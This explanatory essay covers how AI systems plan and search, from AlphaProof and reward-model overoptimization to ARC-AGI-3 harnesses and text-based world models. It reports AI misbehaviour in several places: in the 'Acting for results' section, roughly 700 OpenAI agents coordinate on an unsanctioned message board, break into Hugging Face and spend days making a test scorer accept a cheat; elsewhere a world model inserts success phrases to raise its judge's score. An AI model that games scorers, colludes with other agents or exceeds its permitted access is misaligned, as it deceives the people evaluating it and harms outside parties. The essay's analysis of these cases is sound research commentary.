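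Additional search still helped, but it took far more computation. Increasing the search time from two minutes to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's specialized chips raised the success rate on past Olympiad problems from 33.2% to 43.7%. For each problem that remained unsolved, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants and trained on them. With 500 chip-days per problem, this raised the rate to 58.3%.

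At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of special training for that problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result as the first AI performance at silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, because the automatic translator got only about 60% of Olympiad problems right on the first attempt and a proof of a mistranslated problem earns no points.

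In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The AlphaProof paper, published in *Nature* that November, described the Olympiad as still out of reach for language models, but the July results had already made that out of date.

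The 2025 systems showed that an Olympiad gold medal doesn't require a formal verifier or a tree of tactics. They still used search. Google said that its entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions in parallel before answering. The two years aren't a controlled comparison, because the problems differed and the language models had improved. AlphaProof's remaining advantage is that its proofs need no human grader, which matters far more to someone who wants to rely on thousands of new proofs than it does for six competition problems.

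### Research mathematics in 2026

Some research problems also come with a score that a program can compute. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses a method called evolutionary search, in which language models rewrite programs and the system tests the results and builds on the ones that score best. Researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to variants of the moving sofa problem, the task of finding the largest flat shape that can get around the corners of a corridor. A program can score each shape by its area. But finding a large shape only proves that the maximum area is *at least* that large. Proving that no larger shape exists requires an argument about every possible shape, and there is no simple way to score a partial proof.

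*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a looser form of search with a problem of this second kind. The system, built on Gemini, first agrees on goals with a mathematician. A coordinating agent then starts several lines of work in parallel, and other agents look up papers, write proofs, run code and review the results. The system records failed attempts so that later attempts don't repeat them. Because the proofs are informal, language models review them and can make mistakes. The mathematician can step in at any time.

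The researchers tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped to write Tier 4, the problems were meant to be ones that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The co-mathematician organises the work of an existing Gemini model without extra training. It solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), more than double the 19% that the model solved by itself.

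Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two systems took different tests, so their scores don't show that a better model made the scaffolding unnecessary. Epoch reviewed FrontierMath between the two results and found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Astra's score comes from a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, whereas the co-mathematician may have lost points for correct answers because the old answer key was wrong. A fair test would run both systems on the corrected problems, and also run the co-mathematician's scaffold with Astra inside it.

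### When search pays

Search works best with a verifier that can reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 1% of its attempts. A hundred attempts will probably include a correct answer, and a perfect verifier will find it. But if the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and more attempts won't change that proportion. For 99% of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier must accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

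The number of branches also matters. Five options at each of three steps give 125 paths, and a program could examine them all, but over 40 steps they give about 10²⁸, so the search has to rely on its score to discard nearly all of them. The score's mistakes compound, like the step errors in PAN 2's longer plans. If the search keeps the right branch 95% of the time at each step, that branch has only a 13% chance of surviving all 40 steps.

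AlphaProof could search for long proofs because Lean checked its tactics along the way. A business plan has no such check. Software falls between the two, since tests can reject many bad programs but can also pass one that does the wrong thing in a situation they don't cover.

### How search exploits an imperfect score

For most writing and advice, developers score answers with a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Like Dreamer's simulator, the reward model has errors that a wider search is more likely to exploit.

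*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" score instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the large reward model scored that answer.

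They measured the strength of the selection by how far it moves the system's answers from the language model's usual ones. This divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by ranking the model's possible answers by the small model's score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so it is that many times as likely as a single answer to fall near u. The divergence is the logarithm of this ratio averaged over the best of n, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). That average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

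Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term represents real improvement, and the second the growing harm from the reward model's errors. The last column below uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.3, and sets the average single answer at zero.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Divergence (KL) | d | True score (R) |
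|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, or about 43 answers here. Beyond that point, sampling more answers raises the small reward model's score but makes the chosen answers worse. At 60,000 answers, most of the benefit of searching is gone. The researchers chose their formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

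The decline suggests that the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers, as they would be if it gave high scores to some feature that people don't like. Random errors can't easily explain the decline. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true score would keep growing, though more slowly than it seemed to.

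Larger reward models and more training data both helped. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't move the peak much, so it didn't protect against a flawed reward model. Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also produced a rise and then a fall, so a system that doesn't search when it answers can have the same problem.

More recent work supports the basic finding with larger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate it. Performance grew roughly in line with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed divergence. Searching harder raises K, but once K passes log M, the amount of data limits performance, which can level off or fall. In practice, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for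 reasoning tasks because its model learned to exploit them. It used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training.

Both studies used networks as judges, so neither shows where the peak would be with human judges. The peak would probably vary by task, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop searching.

### The four questions

1. Tree of Thoughts predicts results inside the language model, which writes down what each step would leave. AlphaProof doesn't need to predict what a tactic will do, because Lean carries it out. Best-of-n selection predicts nothing about what will happen after someone uses the answer.
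2. GPT-4's own ratings guide Tree of Thoughts. AlphaProof uses a learned estimate of the steps remaining, but only Lean can declare a proof finished. For open-ended writing the score usually comes from a reward model, which a wide search can exploit.
3. The number of options ranges from about 70 nodes in the Game of 24 to thousands of simulations in AlphaProof and 60,000 complete answers in the largest best-of-n test. In every case the language model has to propose an option before the search can choose it.
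4. Tree of Thoughts looks at most three equations ahead in the Game of 24, and AlphaProof looks as far as the end of a proof. Both searches stop when the answer is complete, so harm that follows from using the answer counts only if the score anticipates it.

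## Reasoning models that plan without a separate planner

Schultz and colleagues taught a language model to search by giving it finished search trees to copy. Reasoning models can learn to try approaches, check them and backtrack without such examples, by being rewarded for correct answers. If this works on unfamiliar problems, a frontier system may not need a separate world model or search program.

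### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* documents the method in detail. DeepSeek started from V3, a model pretrained mainly on text, and trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked reasoning. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers, working code and the required format, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

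The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its answers, and those answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. The average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so A averages about +0.36 for answers with a check and −0.04 for answers without one. Training will therefore make the model check its work more often, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

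R1-Zero developed this way. Its score on the AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In one answer, it stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait" and called this an "aha moment", then went back over its steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 to imitate a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the rule-based training with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then combined the best answers from that stage with other material to make about 800,000 new examples to imitate. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

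The chain of reasoning can do the work of all three parts of a planner. When a model writes that a certain substitution would leave an equation with no solution, and then tries another, it has predicted a result, judged it and moved to a new option. But no outside program makes the model do this, so it can also commit to its first idea, or find an error and carry on.

### New ability or better use of old ability

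R1-Zero may have improved because it learned to reason, or because it learned to do reliably what V3 could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had not produced fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. They suggested this might be because the training explored the vast space of possible texts poorly, or because it lacked tasks in which the model acts and sees the results over several turns.

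The GRPO formula suggests why the limit arises. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and A is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning with verifiers generally, the problems that most require new reasoning give no signal. As its title indicates, the paper also holds that a better sequence of problems can get around this.

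Later work supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved all 29 when it could sample 64 answers to each. In short training runs, much of the gain came from learning the expected format, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning. The paper also identified a set of internal features that the model relied on for arithmetic, but switching these on in the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain.

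A model may even get much of the benefit without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from the base model in a way that increases its tilt toward more probable answers. If one answer is twice as likely as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. This method came close to the results of reinforcement learning on several tests, and sometimes beat them, but it needs extra computation for each answer.

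The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new ability comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which trained models on synthetic problems so that the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems the models could solve given many attempts when the problems were slightly harder than those they could already solve, but not when pretraining had already covered the problems well or when the problems were far too hard.

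Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind correct answers to rule out lucky guesses, but this is hard to do at scale.

The distinction between ability and reliability matters less for an agent than it does in these experiments. Errors compound over a long task, as they did in PAN 2's plans, so an untrained model that gets each step right half the time would finish a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. Even if that counts as being able to do the task, the model would be useless for it. An agent also can't make 64 attempts at an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

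### Plans inside the network

A model may also look ahead in its internal activity without writing anything down, so its text is only part of the evidence of planning. Researchers can test for this by changing that activity.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that writes no hidden reasoning first, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". They found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though this broke the rhyme.

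The model had therefore picked an ending for the line and chosen the earlier words to lead to it. It had also considered more than one ending, which is some evidence that it compared them. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment doesn't show that the model predicts how its words will affect a reader.

Bush and colleagues ran a similar test for actions on a Sokoban agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The agent usually took the long route. They could redirect a box in the same way. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This ability appeared during training at about the same time as the internal plans, which is what we would expect if the agent used the extra time to search.

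In both experiments, changing a plan changed behaviour accordingly, which is better evidence than a pattern that correlates with behaviour. Neither experiment involved a frontier model on a long task. The evidence for such cases comes mostly from tests in which a system could not do well without modelling and planning.

### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the most useful such test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning.

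The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and tried to make every game different from existing games and from each other. Except on some opening levels, a player acting at random should win less than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people completed. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help little.

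The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number that a fairly efficient person took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels that it doesn't complete count as zero. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15 to 5/15. Suppose that a system completes the first three with one, two and four times as many actions as the person. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%.

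Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason between moves for any length of time without losing points. The test therefore favours looking ahead over trial and error. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times as many actions as a human takes, when completing the level would earn only 4%.

A score of 100% exceeds average human performance. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

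### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

At the release in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. A system that finished every level on the last permitted move would have scored about 4%, so models then were failing most levels, not just playing them inefficiently.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
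| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees at each turn. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

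According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a single standard set-up allows fair comparisons. It has since adopted both approaches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Many people compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

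Reasoning effort affected Astra's scores much more when the harness discarded the model's reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning set to "none". On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with "none" (35.2%) than at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

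The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to whether a language model can plan by itself, because the adapter supplies memory, which human players also have, but no model of the game and no search. The Standard score better indicates how well a model can write down what it has learned.

Astra's notes look much like a world model. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules connecting them and the next several moves in a shorthand it made up for each game. Claude Opus 5 had already begun to translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections, according to The Decoder. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It must have inferred the rules from a few observations and done most of the trial and error internally, or at least out of sight, because trying moves until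 something worked would have taken more actions.

One reason for caution is that a developer could train a model on thousands of imitation games. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that earlier tests in the series leaked into training: Gemini 3 used the standard numbering of their colours although its prompt didn't mention it. The private games' unfamiliar mechanics limit the benefit of training on imitations but can't rule it out. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, as ARC Prize stresses, whereas an office has neither. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

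The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report. They suggest that the gap between harnesses has persisted, at about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Entrants with explicit models

Systems with explicit search did better than language models at first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose won a trial competition in 2025 with 12.58%, and Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%. StochasticGoose trained a small network, as it played, to predict which actions would change the screen, and concentrated on those. Blind Squirrel built a graph of every screen it had seen and the actions connecting them, and learned to estimate which actions led towards the end of a level. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a system that also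 used a graph of states, and clearly outperformed the language models of the time without training a network.

These methods needed many moves. A graph only records what happened after each action from each screen, whereas a player who works out that a key rotates an object can predict screens it has never visited. StochasticGoose's developer told Scarfe in an interview that its approach collapsed when the organisers began to score efficiency.

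The more successful explicit models are programs that language models write for themselves. Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced in July, has a model do the following:

1. It decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
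3. It runs the program against the record of past moves, and corrects it where the predictions were wrong.
4. It plans inside the program, then acts and watches for surprises.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%, and two Claude models together reached 99%. *OPINE-World* (2026) also writes its world model as a program and prioritizes exploration that could expose mistakes in its account of what the game contains.

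Zeng and colleagues' scores are self-reported and come from the public games, which are easier. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. A harness that works on one game can also fail on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game. Still, Sol's improvement is too large to come from reruns alone. Much of what it lacked in July was a reliable way to record and test its ideas about a game.

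Two months later, Astra did about as well on the harder semi-private games without Schema. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote such tools itself. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols and then wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. This is explicit planning with a separate world model, but the language model wrote both the planner and the world model for a single game.

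The 2026 competition, which required systems to run offline, also suggested that less added structure may be enough. One of the three prize-winning entries in June used an open OpenAI language model, and ARC Prize notes that that entry's best run had all the author's extra components turned off. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the final with 72.56%. The runner-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

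*ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into models in this way. It cites the precedent of chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into its o1 model.

### Acting for results

A model that can predict results and plan in an unfamiliar game has most of what it needs to be a consequentialist system in Arbital's sense. It may not use those abilities in its ordinary work, but an incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that it can.

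OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent several days trying to make the scorer accept it.

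The agents seem to have chosen actions for their results. They worked on what would decide their score, and kept working on it when their first solution was not enough. A fixed habit of cheating would not easily explain days of coordinated research into one obstacle.

Parts of it may have other explanations. Reinforcement learning could have rewarded earlier versions for probing scorers, in which case the agents investigated out of habit, even if they planned how to do it. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, so the tendency was far from universal. The written record also isn't wholly reliable, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

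A controlled experiment, unlike an incident, can separate a model's effort from its ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues asked how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. Their tasks involved measuring and stacking blocks. They tested each skill separately to estimate how well a model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. A model that can measure blocks accurately but stops after one rough measurement is not very goal-directed.

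Most of the models performed below their abilities. Urging them to try harder helped only moderately, and models that underperformed in this way on one task tended to do so on others. The study tested models from early 2025, well before the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so the difference between the two findings may partly reflect a change over time. It may also reflect what training rewards, since a model trained to pursue scores can work persistently to raise a score but put little effort into stacking blocks.

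### The four questions

1. A reasoning model predicts results within the language model, partly in its written reasoning and partly in internal activity that researchers have only begun to read. With access to a computer, it can also write a world model as a program and consult that.
2. Its own judgement scores the results when it acts. Verifiers and other rewards shaped that judgement during training, and the Hugging Face agents show that a model may come to care about the scorer more than the task.
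3. It has no fixed number of options. It may compare two rhymes, try several approaches to a proof in turn, or write a search program that checks thousands of moves. Hidden reasoning makes the number hard to count.
4. The rhyme experiment found a plan one line long, and the longer levels of ARC-AGI-3 take people about 50 actions. The Hugging Face agents pursued one aim for days, though they may have planned it a piece at a time.

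## Language models trained to predict the results of actions

Reasoning models learn to predict results only as far as prediction helps them earn rewards. Developers can also train a language model to predict directly, by giving it a situation and an action and having it write what happens next. The result is a world model that makes its predictions in text. It might describe the next web page, the output of a command or the new values of a program's variables. Text can describe most office software, so the model doesn't need to generate frames as a video simulator does.

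### Imagining a web page before clicking

An agent on a shopping site can follow a link and come back, but it can't take back an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an agent that tries its options in imagination first. Before each action it does the following:

1. A language model proposes several actions, then removes the ones that look irrelevant.
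2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. GPT-4o rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several imagined results and ratings for each action.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

This is model predictive control that uses sentences instead of latent states. The researchers compared it with a reactive agent, which acts without looking ahead, and with a tree search that visits real pages and backtracks.

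| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 68–88 |
| WebDreamer, imagining with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179–234 |
| WebDreamer, imagining with Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% | – |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | – | – | 749–972 |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer gets most of the benefit of tree search in about a quarter of the time, but takes two to three times as long as the reactive agent. VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that a program can reset. The other two tests use live sites, where nobody can undo a purchase, so tree search isn't practical there. The live tests are also small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five extra tasks out of 104.

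Predicting the pages contributed to WebDreamer's gain, since only a small part of it remained when the researchers had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly. But WebDreamer did best with one step of lookahead and worse with two or three. With more steps, the model simulated clicks on things that its own predicted page didn't contain, and every option began to look promising.

Dreamer-7B, which is unrelated to Hafner's Dreamer, is a small model that the team trained on 3.1 million interactions with web pages. Before this training, using the model to look ahead gave slightly worse results than no lookahead on two of the three tests. After the training, it performed almost as well as GPT-4o.

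### Learning what code does

Programs suit this kind of training because a computer can run them to get the correct prediction. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Most language models learn code as text, but Meta's team also ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables after each line. The model learns to predict how each line of code (the action) changes the variables (the state). If x is 3 and the next line doubles it, the model has to predict that x is now 6.

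The team added 3 million records of software agents trying to fix bugs, and trained the model to predict the computer's responses as well as the agent's next move. They kept the failed attempts, since a failed fix still shows what a command does.

The finished model can step through a program without running it. In one example, it wrote a solution to a programming problem, predicted the solution's output on some test cases, and compared its predictions with the real results. It solved 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, when it could choose among several attempts. The model was also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much the prediction data contributed.

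### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, extended the idea from code to most of the software that agents use. Their model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, simulates seven kinds of environment:

- outside tools that an agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard
- web search
- a Linux terminal
- software engineering in a code repository
- an Android phone
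- a web browser
- a desktop computer

For the last three, the model reads and writes a structured description of what is on the screen instead of an image. It predicts the next observation from its instructions c and everything that has happened so far:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ)

The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages.

1. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict the environment's responses. It also read texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital's information system takes medical knowledge. Many tools simply repeat the request they receive, so training counted only 5% of the text in such echoes.
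2. In supervised fine-tuning, 7,094 examples taught the model to reason in writing about what an action will do before it gives its prediction.
3. In reinforcement learning, a language model judged each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some predictions a program also checked whether the answer was right. The judge's marks counted nine times as much as the program's.

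A world model can exploit a faulty score, just as a policy can. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predicted outputs, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The team countered this with the program's checks and by requiring an exact match wherever only one answer could be right.

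To measure accuracy, the team built a test of 2,170 predictions from real runs, most of them by Claude models. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and scores it from 0 to 100. The contents of a file the agent has just written must match exactly, while a process number only has to look plausible.

| Model | All seven environments | Terminal | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 57.7 | 37.8 |
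| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 56.4 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 54.7 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 47.7 | 46.1 | 26.0 |

A lead of half a point means little on a test the winning team designed, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with Qwen3.5, the model the team started from, is more useful. Training on prediction added 8.7 points to the smaller model and 4.0 to the larger one. The general assistants GPT-5.4 and Claude came close to the dedicated simulator, so much of the knowledge needed to predict the results of actions seems to come with being a good language model.

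In another experiment, the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal tasks alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points for the terminal, and also by 11.8 for search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5.0 for MCP tools. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how environments respond in general. The gains appeared within ten training steps, so the model may also have been learning what the judge scores highly.

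### Practising in a text simulator

The team's first use for Qwen-AgentWorld resembles Dreamer's training in imagination. The team generated 4,000 simulated tasks from a few real records of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on those tasks. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests of such work. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

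Plain simulation helped little on tool-use tasks. It raised the agent's score on the MCPMark benchmark from 21.5 to 24.6 but lowered its score on Tool Decathlon from 32.4 to 31.5. The team then gave the simulator more detail about each environment and instructed it to create difficulties, for example by returning errors or withholding part of a result. After this practice, the agent scored 33.8 on MCPMark and 36.1 on Tool Decathlon.

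For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search. Its score on WideSearch, a test that uses the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same period. The simulated search results were designed to leave out the full answers. The agent learned to open more pages, four per task instead of 2.5, while the agent with the live engine dropped to 1.5. The advantage may therefore come from harder practice, and hiding parts of real search results might work just as well.

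### Prediction as preparation for acting

The second use does away with the separate simulator. The team took an internal 35-billion-parameter checkpoint, trained it only to predict single observations, and then tested it as an agent with no further training. It improved on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
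| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (web research) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training included no data of the kinds that the last three benchmarks test.

The team thinks the agent improved because it now forecasts better before it acts. Its written predictions of what would happen next in terminal tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. The original checkpoint predicted that a routing rule would solve the problem and kept changing routing rules until time ran out. The trained version predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting those rules, so it edited the list of accepted addresses, which worked. These results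 support the team's explanation but don't prove it, because the training may also have improved other things.

The gains also look smaller next to the standard Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which had no prediction training. It scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval, compared with 64.9 for the trained checkpoint, and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, compared with 49.4. Prediction training may have replaced some of the usual training for agents instead of adding to it.

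### Two ways to put prediction inside the policy

Two papers from June 2026 train one model to act and to predict. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, start from the fact that every step of reinforcement learning already records what an action led to. Ordinary training uses only the reward. Their method, PaW, also trains the model to predict the next observation:

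L = L_RL + λ · L_WM

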